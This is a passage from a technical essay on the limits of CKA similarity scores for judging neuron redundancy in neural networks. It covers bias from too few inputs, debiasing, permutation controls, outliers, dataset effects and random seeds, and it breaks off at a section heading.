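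A more damaging case is a network that needs both a strong feature and a weak one for the same kind of job. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that has to classify its inputs by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. The final layer reads each with a simple linear classifier, but in the layer before it, the easy feature accounts for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. If these were the only two components, a subset that lost the hard feature entirely could still score 0.995.

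Most of that layer's neurons respond to the easy feature, which tends to explain more of the activity even in neurons that carry the hard one. A random subset would therefore capture the easy feature quickly, and its CKA would rise quickly too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), an earlier study, warns that methods favouring high-variance features can neglect others that are important to a network's computations.

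The defence shows that large components are often meaningful, so a low score in a few dominant directions is worth investigating. But I think it would also have to show that the small components are unimportant to justify treating a high score as evidence of similar performance. The Flowers results of Nanda and colleagues suggest that they matter, because probes needed most of the layer, while a small part of it was enough for a high score.

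### Readable information and what the network uses

Probes and CKA both depend only on activations. They can indicate what information someone could read from a layer, but not what the rest of the network does with it.

Suppose all nine copies of a in the ten-neuron network have outgoing weights of zero, so the output depends only on b. If we keep one copy of a and silence the other neurons, the subset scores 0.99, but the output no longer varies with the input. Keeping only b leaves the output unchanged, even though that subset scores 0.11. A probe can read the cat-or-dog distinction from the original layer, but the network never uses it. To find out which neurons the network uses, we have to intervene, for example by removing some of them and measuring the change in output.

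Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. Measures like CKA compare how populations of neurons arrange the inputs, but that arrangement can be the same even when the encoding is distributed differently across the neurons. To test this, they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a term to the training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in particular digits.

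Both groups had an average CKA of 0.976 with ordinary networks, and both classified about 98% of the digits correctly. But when the researchers used gradients to estimate which neurons contributed to each answer, they found that the specialised networks relied on more separate groups of neurons for different digits. These networks were also less accurate on heavily blurred digits, averaging 28% against 32%.

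The difference in organisation is clearer than the difference in behaviour. The gap under heavy blur was statistically significant only when the researchers averaged results across several levels of blur. The extra training term also changed how sharply neurons responded to particular digits and how they were connected, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of organisation. It does show that nearly equal CKA scores are compatible with different ways of solving the same task.

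Bertram and colleagues' results on subsets are closer to the redundancy test. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, CKA stayed near its maximum for a random 5% of the neurons. They also compared subsets of about 100 neurons that covered the full range of response patterns with subsets that came from a few clusters of similar neurons. CKA was near its maximum for both, but in one set of recordings from the visual cortex, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier was 0.80 with the varied subset and 0.20 with the clustered one.

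They then chose neurons by their contribution to the first principal component. The 5% that contributed most largely reproduced the full population's scores, including its CKA, although they covered only a narrow range of response patterns. The 5% that contributed least scored much lower. We would expect this because CKA weights variance quadratically. A subset can therefore score well while leaving out most kinds of neuron.

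Removing neurons from a working network tests function more directly. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) used this method to evaluate similarity measures in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, they deleted neurons from the linear layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and CKA tracked the resulting changes in function better than measures based on canonical correlation did. This is evidence that CKA can help rank removals by how much damage they do, but it doesn't establish a score above which a removal is safe. Hayne and colleagues recommend relying on similarity measures that have passed tests of this kind.

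## Errors from too few inputs

In most of the calculations so far, we assumed that we knew a layer's covariances exactly. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited number of inputs. Plain CKA, the usual estimate, is too high when there are few inputs compared with neurons, which makes a layer look more redundant in a subset test than it is.

### Chance correlations don't cancel

Suppose we measure the covariance of two unrelated neurons, each with variance 1, on 100 inputs. The true covariance is 0, but the measured value will typically be about 0.1 above or below it. Linear CKA squares every covariance before adding them up, so positive and negative errors from different pairs of neurons don't cancel. With n inputs, the average squared error is about 1/n.

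One such error is negligible, but a wide layer has millions of them. If we measure 2,048 uncorrelated neurons, each with variance 1, on 500 inputs, each neuron has 2,047 chance covariances, and their squares add up to about 4.1. The neuron's own variance is the only entry in its row of the covariance matrix that should differ from 0, and its square is 1.

We can add these errors to the derivation of the no-redundancy baseline. The squared entries in the subset's k rows now add up to about k(1 + p/n) instead of k. In the same way, the squared norm of the subset's block becomes k(1 + k/n), and that of the whole matrix becomes p(1 + p/n). Dividing as before gives:

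plain subset score ≈ √(k/p) × √((1 + p/n)/(1 + k/n))

The first factor is the baseline and the second is the inflation. For 205 of 2,048 neurons, the true score is 0.32, but the measured score is about 0.34 with 10,000 inputs, 0.60 with 500 and 0.71 with 256. Getting within 0.01 of the true score would take about 29,000 inputs.

With only two inputs, the score gives no information, because any two sets of neurons score exactly 1 as long as each set contains a neuron that responds differently to the two inputs. Centring turns each set's two activation vectors into one vector and its negative, so every Gram matrix is a multiple of the same two-by-two matrix.

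The error is smaller in layers with strong correlations. If all neurons have variance 1, the average squared entry of the covariance matrix is 1 divided by the participation ratio. Chance adds about 1/n to this average, so:

1/(apparent participation ratio) ≈ 1/(true participation ratio) + 1/n

Putting the apparent participation ratio into the earlier formula for the curve gives these plain scores for 205 of 2,048 neurons with equal variances:

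| Inputs | Participation ratio 100 | Participation ratio 500 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

With 1,000 inputs, the score for the layer with 100 effective dimensions is nearly right, but the score for the uncorrelated layer is much too high. With 64 inputs, the test barely distinguishes the two layers.

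The error also affects the DR measure. At a tolerance of 0.9, the CKA-based DR of an uncorrelated layer of 2,048 neurons should be 0.19, but with 500 inputs it comes out at about 0.54. The error also distorts comparisons between networks of different widths. A random tenth of an uncorrelated layer has a true score of 0.32 whether the layer has 512 neurons, as in ResNet18, or 4,096, as in VGG16. With 1,000 inputs, the measured score is about 0.38 for the narrower layer and 0.60 for the wider one.

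### High scores for unrelated data

The same chance covariances produce high scores between unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Plain CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA correctly indicated no similarity.

They cite an approximation from the statistical literature on the RV coefficient. For unrelated sets of p₁ and p₂ features, it is roughly:

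chance score ≈ 1/√((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂))

By this formula, the scores in their comparison should rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71. They level off there because the first table still has only as many features as inputs, and the chance score approaches 1 only when both tables have many more features than inputs.

Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks with recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. Some recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and others from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. As controls, they replaced the recordings with random numbers, or shuffled them so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different photograph.

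With plain CKA, similarity to the brain rose from layer to layer for both the real and the shuffled recordings. The real recordings scored slightly higher than the shuffled ones for fMRI, but no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls and for the real MEG data, and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. Without the shuffled control, the plain scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the networks process images as the brain does.

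In a redundancy test, the chance score matters most for disjoint subsets, which should score zero if the layer's neurons are uncorrelated. The formula above gives two disjoint sets of 205 uncorrelated neurons a plain score of 0.02 with 10,000 inputs, 0.29 with 500, and 0.44 with 256.

### What shuffling the inputs can test

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level depends on width. For two independent sets of d₁ and d₂ uncorrelated features with variance 1, measured on n inputs, the squared covariances between the sets add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average, whether or not the features are normally distributed. After CKA's normalisation, the chance score is roughly proportional to width divided by the number of inputs.

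They also prove that the error occurs even when the representations have some real similarity. In their construction, two representations share part of their signal, so their true CKA is fixed at a value below 1, such as 0.25. If both representations become wider while the number of inputs stays the same, plain CKA still approaches 1.

Instead of deriving a correction for each similarity measure, Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling:

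1. Compute the score for the two activation matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as the other's, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Find a threshold that unrelated data would exceed no more than 5% of the time.
4. Set any score below the threshold to 0, and rescale the rest so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

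In tests on random data, calibration removed the inflation for each of the measures tested. It also changed the evidence on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. On 1,024 pairs of images and texts, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours in the two models still showed the trend.

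However, this calibration is the wrong control for a subset score. Shuffling whole rows tests the hypothesis that two representations have no relationship. That hypothesis is trivially false for a subset and its own layer, because the subset's neurons are also in the layer.

Suppose 205 neurons are compared with the full layer of 2,048 uncorrelated neurons they came from, using 500 inputs. The plain score is about 0.60. Shuffling the subset's rows lowers it to about 0.48, with very little variation between shuffles. The calibrated score is therefore about 0.23 and highly significant, although no neuron in the layer carries information about any other. With more inputs, the calibrated score rises towards 0.32, the no-redundancy baseline. Calibration removes the effect of chance covariances between different neurons, but each neuron in the subset is still compared with itself in the full layer.

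Shuffling each neuron's column separately, before choosing the subset, gives the right control. This breaks the correlations between neurons but keeps each neuron's variance and the number of inputs. Subsets of the shuffled layer then show what plain CKA would be without redundancy. The control also accounts for dominant neurons, which the square-root formula leaves out. An observed score can count as evidence that neurons are correlated only if it exceeds the score from the shuffled layer.

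### Removing each input's comparison with itself

Debiased CKA deals with the error more directly, and the Gram matrix helps explain how. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is the vector's squared length and so is always positive. For a layer of 2,048 uncorrelated neurons, the diagonal entries are about 2,048, while the other entries are typically about 45 in size and can be positive or negative.

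Even two unrelated sets of neurons have Gram matrices with a strong positive diagonal, which raises the cosine between the matrices. This error shrinks as the number of inputs, n, grows, because each matrix has only n diagonal entries but about n² others. Chun and colleagues also trace the bias to the diagonal. The true quantity is an average over pairs of independently chosen inputs, but the plain estimate includes terms that pair an input with itself.

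The standard remedy is the Song correction, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in an updated version of their paper. Let K and L be the two Gram matrices before centring, with every diagonal entry replaced by 0. The corrected HSIC is:

HSIC = [S − 2R/(n − 2) + t_K t_L/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

S is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. R is the sum, over all inputs, of the input's row total in K times its row total in L. t_K and t_L are the totals of all entries in K and in L. The terms after S centre the matrices, which takes a different form when the diagonal is missing. Debiased CKA uses this formula for the HSIC between the two sets and for each set's HSIC with itself, and it needs at least four inputs.

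Plain CKA lies between 0 and 1, but debiased CKA can range from −1 to 1. A negative score means the squared covariances are smaller than we would expect by chance. For example, the cat-or-dog neuron a and the outdoors-or-indoors neuron b have a covariance of exactly 0 on the four toy photographs, so their plain score is 0. For the debiased score, S is −4, R is 4, and both totals are −4, so the part in square brackets is −4 − 4 + 16/6 = −5.33. For either neuron with itself, the same part is 12 − 4 + 16/6 = 10.67. The debiased score is therefore −5.33/10.67 = −0.5.

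Four inputs are too few for a real test, even with the correction. The correction removes the systematic error in HSIC but not the noise, so a single estimate from few inputs can still be far off. It is also meant for inputs sampled from a larger collection. If the four photographs were the only ones of interest, the uncorrected score of 0 would be exact, and correcting it would introduce an error.

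The correction can leave some bias in larger samples too, because CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* includes the warning that "CKA may still be biased" when the correction is on. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, gives the same caution in a comparison of ten text encoders.

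The correction also assumes that the inputs are independent, so rows that resemble one another are a problem. Suppose an activation matrix has one row for each position in a 7-by-7 grid. Positions from the same photograph tend to have similar activations, so the 4,900 rows from 100 photographs provide much less information than 4,900 separate inputs would. Removing the diagonal excludes each position's comparison with itself but keeps its comparisons with neighboring positions. The same applies to tokens from one text. Related rows are also a problem for shuffling, so Gröger and colleagues recommend permutations that keep them together.

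Debiasing leaves the no-redundancy baseline in place, as it should. It removes the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which contains each input's similarity to itself, whereas the baseline comes from the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which contains each neuron's variance. A random tenth of an uncorrelated layer should therefore get a debiased score of about 0.32, whether we use 500 inputs or 10,000.

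### Why not correct for the neurons as well?

The estimator that Chun and colleagues developed for brain recordings removes both kinds of self-comparison. The Song correction can't remove a neuron's comparison with itself because it starts from Gram matrices, which already sum over all the neurons. The new estimator works from the individual activations, so it can also leave out the terms that pair a neuron with itself.

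In plain CKA, having few inputs raises the score and having few neurons lowers it. In the earlier example of two sets of 200 neurons from a representation with 300 equally strong dimensions, debiased CKA gives about 0.40 instead of 1. With 200 inputs, plain CKA would give about 0.63, which is closer to 1 only because the two errors partly cancel.

The new estimator is designed to estimate the value for the population behind a sample, so it would give random subsets of nearly any layer a score of about 1. Removing the self-comparisons from the covariance matrix leaves only the squared covariances between different neurons. On average, these are as large in a random subset as in the whole layer, whether the layer has 10 effective dimensions or 500. The correction removes the diagonal share q, the only number that distinguishes the subset curves of different layers. If the neurons are exactly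 uncorrelated, the remaining covariances are all zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

To get a score of 1, we would have to leave each neuron's comparison with itself out of both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. The estimator leaves these out only when it compares a population with itself, as it does in the denominator. If we entered a subset and its layer as two different populations, the numerator would still include them for the shared neurons, and the score would be about 1/(1 − q), or 1.32 for a layer of 2,048 neurons with equal variances and a participation ratio of 500.

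For the redundancy test, then, the appropriate estimate is the one that corrects for inputs but not for neurons.

### Scores computed in batches

Computing plain HSIC on small batches to save memory and averaging the results does not remove the error from too few inputs, even though the average draws on every input. Each batch's estimate contains the error for a sample of that size, and averaging reduces only the random variation between batches. For the random tenth of an uncorrelated layer, 10,000 images give a plain score of 0.34 if we use them all at once, 0.71 if we average over batches of 256, and 0.89 with batches of 64.

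Averaging over batches works with the Song correction, because an average of unbiased estimates is itself unbiased. A program should average each of the three HSIC terms over the batches and divide only once, at the end. If it instead averages the batches' CKA scores, the bias from taking a ratio of noisy estimates stays as large as it is for a single batch. Even when done correctly, batching gives a noisier estimate than using every pair of inputs, because it never compares inputs from different batches.

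Nanda and colleagues' appendix gives the plain formula for HSIC, but not the number of images or the batch size behind their subset scores. They used code from an earlier project called STIR, which tests whether two networks ignore the same changes to an image. For that project, *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) used linear CKA on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and averaged over five runs.

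The code's documentation, *Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR) Paper* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022), describes two versions of CKA. One processes all the inputs together, and the other works in batches and is "inspired by" a package called PyTorch-Model-Compare. Code from that package also appears in GreatX, a library for graph neural networks, where it sets the diagonals to zero, applies the Song correction and sums the HSIC terms before dividing, which is the right procedure. STIR's batch version may do the same, but it could also differ from the package. Neither the appendix nor the documentation establishes which version produced the published subset scores, or how it combined batches.

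We can still estimate how much this affects the main result, in which a random tenth of the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored above 0.9. Assuming neurons with equal variances, a score of exactly 0.9 would fall to about 0.895 after correction if it came from plain CKA on 1,000 images, to about 0.88 if it was averaged over batches of 256, and to about 0.64 with batches of 64. With batches of 55, a random tenth of a layer with no redundancy would score 0.9.

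The conclusion that this layer has correlated neurons is therefore safe unless the batches were very small. Small batches are a greater concern for the standard ResNet50 because its participation ratio seems to be higher. Its score of about 0.8 between two random fifths of the layer implied a participation ratio of at most about 128. If that score came from plain CKA, the limit rises to about 147 with 1,000 images and 257 with batches of 256. With batches of about 137 images or fewer, chance covariances alone could account for the entire score.

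## Comparing scores across datasets

A subset's score depends on both the layer and the inputs used to compute it. It is calculated from means, variances and covariances over those inputs, so the same neurons can look interchangeable on one dataset and unrelated on another.

A subset of neurons can score differently on different datasets even when the network is unchanged. In the layer with two copies of the cat-or-dog neuron a and one outdoors-or-indoors neuron b, {a} scores 0.894 on the four balanced photographs. If every photograph shows an outdoor scene, b is constant, so centring turns it into zeros and {a} scores 1. If every photograph shows a cat, a is constant instead, so {b} scores 1 and {a} has no score.

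The choice of inputs can affect the score even when they cover the whole range evenly. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe four neurons whose preferred directions are spaced evenly around a circle. Each neuron responds only to directions within 90 degrees of its own. They found that, for four fixed test directions, rotating all the preferred directions together changes the Gram matrix, although a linear readout can recover the direction equally well. Rotating the test directions has the same effect. From their formulas, we can calculate that two neighbouring neurons have a CKA score of 0.77 against all four when the test directions match the preferred ones, and 1 when the test directions fall halfway between them.

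Yamins and Nayebi state that a CKA score from a finite set of inputs applies only to the representations of those inputs, unless the inputs are enough to determine the representation for the task.

### How inputs create dominant directions

*Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) compared the activations of two fixed networks, the image network DINOv2 and the language model GPT-2, on data from one source and on shifted data. The means and covariances of the activations differed in every comparison.

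Scores can differ across datasets partly because the number of classes differs. Suppose a layer's activations differ only between classes, and the class averages are all equally far apart. The activations then vary equally along nine dimensions with ten classes, and along 99 with 100 classes. By the approximate formula for the curve, a random tenth of 2,048 neurons would score 0.98 with ten classes and 0.83 with 100.

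In real datasets, some class averages are closer together than others, since a cat usually looks more like a dog than like a truck. The adversarially trained ResNet50's scores implied at most about 53 effective dimensions, apparently even on the datasets with about 100 classes. A few broad distinctions must therefore account for most of the variance on those datasets.

Inputs far from the training data can also produce a representation dominated by a few directions. A network that has learned to recognise objects may respond to tissue samples mainly by their colour or brightness. If so, the activations of most neurons rise and fall together, and almost any subset scores high. Restricting a dataset to narrow content, such as dogs, can lower or raise the score. It removes the broad differences between categories, which lowers the score if many finer differences remain and raises it if only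 one or two do.

Pooling two datasets can create a dominant direction that neither has alone. Suppose all 2,048 neurons are uncorrelated within each dataset and have variance 1, but each neuron's mean differs by one standard deviation between the datasets. In an equal mixture, every pair of neurons has a covariance of 0.25 or −0.25, and a random tenth of the layer scores 0.95, compared with 0.32 on either dataset alone. The increase comes only from which dataset each image belongs to.

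### Why probes can disagree when CKA agrees

Nanda and colleagues found similar CKA curves on four datasets but very different probe curves. This may be because each dataset has a few strong directions, which determine the CKA curve, and many weak ones, which matter only for some tasks. Sorting 102 kinds of flower, for example, may require fine distinctions that account for little of the variance.

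Suppose a layer of 2,048 neurons has ten directions with variance 1 and 500 with variance 0.01, spread evenly over the neurons. A random tenth of the neurons has a CKA of about 0.95 with the whole layer. But those 205 neurons can span at most 205 of the 510 dimensions, so the subset must lose much of the information in the weak directions. Replacing the layer with the subset would barely reduce performance on a task that uses only the ten strong directions, but could reduce it a lot on a task that needs the weak ones. CKA doesn't use labels, so its score is the same for both tasks.

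This explanation still needs testing. CIFAR-100 suits a first test because each image has both one of 100 narrow labels and one of 20 broad ones. Training probes for both sets of labels on the same random subsets of neurons would keep the images, and therefore the subset scores, the same. If the narrow labels required many more neurons, the difference would have to come from the task.

Testing whether low variance is the reason requires another measurement:

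1. Draw a random subset and use linear regression to predict each of the layer's principal components from it, checking the predictions on new images.
2. Delete the components that the subset predicts poorly from the full layer, and record how much variance they held.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and compare its accuracy with that of a probe on the subset.

If the explanation is right, the deleted components should hold little variance, and deleting them should lower accuracy on Flowers to about the subset's level while hardly affecting Pets. If accuracy on Flowers stays high, the subset's probe must be failing for another reason. The training procedure could be the cause, because a probe with a fixed learning rate learns weak features slowly. Rescaling all the components to equal variance and training the probes until they stop improving would test this.

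Probes on the lowest-variance components did so poorly that the useful weak directions are probably in the middle of the variance range.

The CKA curves may also agree less closely than they appear to. If a layer's participation ratio doubles from 10 to 20, the score of a random tenth falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, and another doubling lowers it to 0.92. Comparing 1/score² − 1 instead makes such differences easier to see near the top of the scale, because this quantity is proportional to the diagonal share q for a given subset size.

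### How well similarity transfers between datasets

The most extensive evidence comes from comparisons of complete networks. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 pretrained vision networks on 23 datasets, including everyday objects, flowers, pets, aircraft, satellite images and medical scans. They computed linear CKA for every pair of networks on each dataset, then correlated the scores between datasets to see whether pairs that were relatively similar on one were also relatively similar on another.

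The average correlation between pairs of datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the order of the scores transferred fairly well but far from perfectly. Correlations with the other datasets were lowest for medical images and photographs of aircraft.

Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent pattern of similarities across datasets. Networks trained to match images with text came next, and supervised classifiers were the least consistent. For example, many classifiers were similar to one another on Pets but not on ImageNet. Architecture and size mattered less than the training objective. The groups also differed in training data, but a comparison based on six networks, chosen to vary the objective while controlling for architecture and size, gave the same main result.

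Ciernik and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn features that are tied to their training classes and don't transfer well to other images. Nanda and colleagues studied classifiers, so the agreement between their CKA curves may not extend to more unusual datasets. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores themselves stay the same. If every score halved on a new dataset, the correlation between the old and new scores would be 1, but a subset that had scored 0.9 would score 0.45.

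Networks with similar representations, as measured by CKA, tended to have similar probe accuracy on Flowers and Pets, but this relationship was weak on ImageNet. Yet high CKA scores for subsets of neurons were most misleading on Flowers. CKA can therefore be useful for comparing whole networks on a dataset without being a good guide to the effect of dropping neurons there.

Smaller studies also show that CKA scores depend on the choice of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes an experiment in which shifted inputs significantly changed the scores, although scores on familiar and shifted inputs were correlated. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 276 pairs of language models on general text, two sets of mathematical problems and questions about truthfulness. Scores on general text agreed relatively poorly with scores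 on GSM8K, one of the mathematical sets.

Ciernik and colleagues also tested how many images linear CKA needs. They took between one and 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that the scores had settled by ten per class, or 10,000 images. For six of the networks, they then drew 500 random sets of 10,000 images, and the scores barely changed between sets. This is good evidence that 10,000 images give a repeatable score for such networks on ImageNet, but the scores could still be biased by having too few inputs, because that bias affects every sample of the same size in the same way.

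### When a few inputs move

A few unusual inputs can change CKA more than all the others combined. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove this for two copies of the same activations. In one copy, they move some of the inputs a distance c in a single direction and leave the rest in place. As c grows, the linear CKA between the copies approaches:

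ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/(average ‖x‖²) × √(participation ratio)

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs that stay in place, m is the average of their centred activation vectors, x is the centred activation vector of any input, and the participation ratio is the original copy's. When c is very large, the altered copy's Gram matrix depends almost entirely on which inputs moved, so the limit measures how much of the original arrangement the split between moved and unmoved inputs explains.

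A single outlier is the special case ρ = 1/n, because after centring, moving one input away from the others has the same effect as moving all the others away from it. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier of typical original length, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs are arranged identically in both copies.

Davari and colleagues then took real activations from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted those for all the images of one class, without crossing the boundaries that a linear classifier used to separate the classes. CKA with the original activations fell to nearly 0, although the same classifier still classified more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Shifting the activations for one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but they had to move much farther.

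Davari and colleagues also changed CKA by retraining a network while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% after they maximised the similarity between all its layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. In the network with maximised similarity, some images from one class had moved far from the rest in a shared direction, although this was not part of the training objective. They say that some of these changes may be rare in practice, and that they aim to encourage caution, not to discredit CKA.

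Later studies confirmed the effect. In *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) found that CKA fell as they moved two clusters of points apart, even though the arrangement within each cluster stayed the same. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) took two identical sets of points and moved 2% of the points in one set, each in a random direction. CKA fell to nearly 0 as the distance grew, both for 1,000 artificial points and for a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

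Soares and colleagues also tested an index that measures how often a statement such as "A is closer to B than to C" is true in both sets. It stayed near 0.94 on the artificial points because about 94% of triples contain no moved point.

### Outliers that raise a subset score

In all these tests, the outliers were extreme in only one of the two representations. A subset's activations are part of its layer's, so an input that excites most of the layer's neurons is extreme in both and raises the subset score.

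Suppose 2,048 neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1 on 10,000 images, except that one image drives every neuron t standard deviations from its average. That image adds about t²/10,000 to the size of every covariance. Leaving aside chance covariances, plain CKA for a random tenth of the neurons is then:

| Distance of the one image, in standard deviations per neuron | Subset score |
|---|---|
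| 0 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

A group of similar outliers doesn't have to be nearly as extreme. If 100 of the 10,000 images move the neurons three standard deviations in the same direction, the score rises to 0.79.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found such groups in real networks. In very deep or wide image classifiers, long runs of consecutive layers had high CKA scores with one another. The cause was a small group of "dominant" images, whose values along the first principal component were sometimes orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network, these images all had blue backgrounds. Plain blue images, made by copying one pixel across the whole picture, activated the layers even more strongly.

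When Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant 10% of the images, the high similarity between these layers disappeared in all three networks they tested this way. In one, removing 1% was enough. The layers had seemed similar mainly because they all separated the same few images from the rest. A random subset of neurons could score high against its layer for the same reason, even if it reproduced little of how the layer arranges ordinary images.

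The Song correction removes most of the effect of a single outlier but not the effect of a group of outliers. A single outlier affects the Gram matrix mainly through its dot product with itself, which the correction leaves out. Images in a group also have large dot products with one another, which the correction keeps. Nguyen and colleagues used the corrected estimate, and the dominant images still determined their results.

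If 200 images are extreme outliers, each in a different random direction, the other images hardly affect CKA. Plain CKA for a random tenth of 2,048 neurons then tends towards 0.75, whatever the layer's score on ordinary images. The outliers therefore raise the score of a layer whose neurons are uncorrelated but lower that of a layer with few effective dimensions.

An outlier can also excite just one neuron. If one image in 10,000 moves a neuron's activation about 1,000 standard deviations from its average, the neuron's variance rises about 100-fold. Most random subsets containing a tenth of the layer's neurons then score low, as in the earlier layer with one dominant neuron.

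A simple check is to recompute the subset score with the same neurons after removing the 1% of images farthest from the average, and then the farthest 10%. If the score changes a lot, it mostly reflects those images. Ciernik and colleagues limited the problem by scaling every activation vector to length 1 before computing CKA. This stops an image from dominating through the size of its activations, but it also changes the representation by discarding any information in the vectors' lengths.

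### Similarity already present in the pixels

Even without outliers, similarity between inputs can make representations look alike. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of any network, including an untrained one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this similarity between raw inputs confounds CKA.

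One test compared first-layer representations in ResNet-18 networks using 20 CIFAR-10 images. Two networks scrambled by adding random noise to their weights had a CKA of 0.99. A pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored 0.95, although they should have been more similar. With so few images, sample-size bias probably raised both scores, but it can't easily explain why the scrambled pair scored higher.

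To correct for the inputs, Cui and colleagues compute a Gram matrix from the raw pixels. They scale this matrix to best fit each network's Gram matrix, subtract it, remove any negative eigenvalues from the result, and then compute CKA. The corrected scores were 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained ones.

The correction also made some comparisons across datasets more consistent. One test added increasing amounts of noise to a network's weights and checked whether the less noisy of two versions reliably scored as more similar to the original across 19 kinds of image corruption. With the correction, the share of successful comparisons rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The correction helped much less in predicting differences in accuracy on corrupted images, where the average rank correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

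For a subset score, the correction would test whether the chosen neurons reproduce what the layer adds to the pixels. This matters most in early layers, where many neurons may just follow the image's brightness. Pixel similarity is probably less important in the penultimate layer, where Nanda and colleagues computed their main scores. Cui and colleagues found that their correction helped mainly in shallow layers, and they acknowledge that the inputs' influence may not be simply additive in deeper ones. As with debiasing, a layer without redundancy would still score above zero after the correction.

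### What to hold fixed

A difference in scores between datasets can be attributed to what the images show only if the rest of the procedure is the same. Every dataset should contribute as many inputs as the smallest one has. Even with debiased CKA, using equal numbers of inputs helps keep the noise comparable.

Preprocessing includes everything done to an image before it enters the network and to its activations afterwards. Resizing is one example. CIFAR images are tiny, so enlarging them makes them look blurred. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that low resolution partly explains why CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave such consistent results.

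The activations also need to be preprocessed the same way on every dataset. Each dataset needs to be centred with its own averages, because subtracting ImageNet's averages from activations for flowers leaves an offset that all the flower images share, which can raise the score. Standardising the neurons separately on each dataset can also distort comparisons, because a neuron that barely responds to flowers would count as much as any other on Flowers, even if its small variations were mostly noise.

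A change in class balance can change a score even when the dataset contains the same kinds of image. If 90% of both the cat and the dog photographs show outdoor scenes, instead of half, the variance of b falls from 1 to 0.36. In the layer with two copies of a and one of b, the score of {a} then rises from 0.894 to 0.98, and that of {b} falls from 0.447 to 0.18.

Ciernik and colleagues used stratified sampling, which makes samples from one dataset comparable but usually preserves that dataset's class proportions. To compare two datasets, we should take equal numbers of images from every class and, where possible, use the same number of classes. For example, we could compare CIFAR-10 with several random sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Using the same random subsets of neurons on both datasets would also keep us from mistaking chance differences between subsets for differences between the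 datasets.

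## Comparing scores across random seeds

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. Three kinds of random choice can change a subset score, and an error bar covers only the kind that researchers varied between measurements.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the error bar describes |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons are in the subset | The network and the inputs | How much the subsets of one network differ |
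| Which inputs the network processes | The network and the subset | How much the score depends on the sample of inputs |
| The network's initial weights and the order of its training data | The training recipe and the inputs | How much networks from the same recipe differ |

Nanda and colleagues' error bars are standard deviations over five random picks of neurons. They downloaded most of their networks, including the two versions of ResNet50 in their main comparison, and used one trained copy of each. The error bars therefore do not measure how much the scores would change for a ResNet50 trained from another seed, and drawing more subsets of neurons would not fix this.

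In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction between an "artifact" (one trained model) and the "procedure" that produced it. They trained BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. The original BERT performed within the range of the new models on most tasks, but it beat all 25 on one language task and did worse than them on another. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this. Even so, a single published model can be a poor guide to what its training procedure usually produces.

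### Small spread without redundancy

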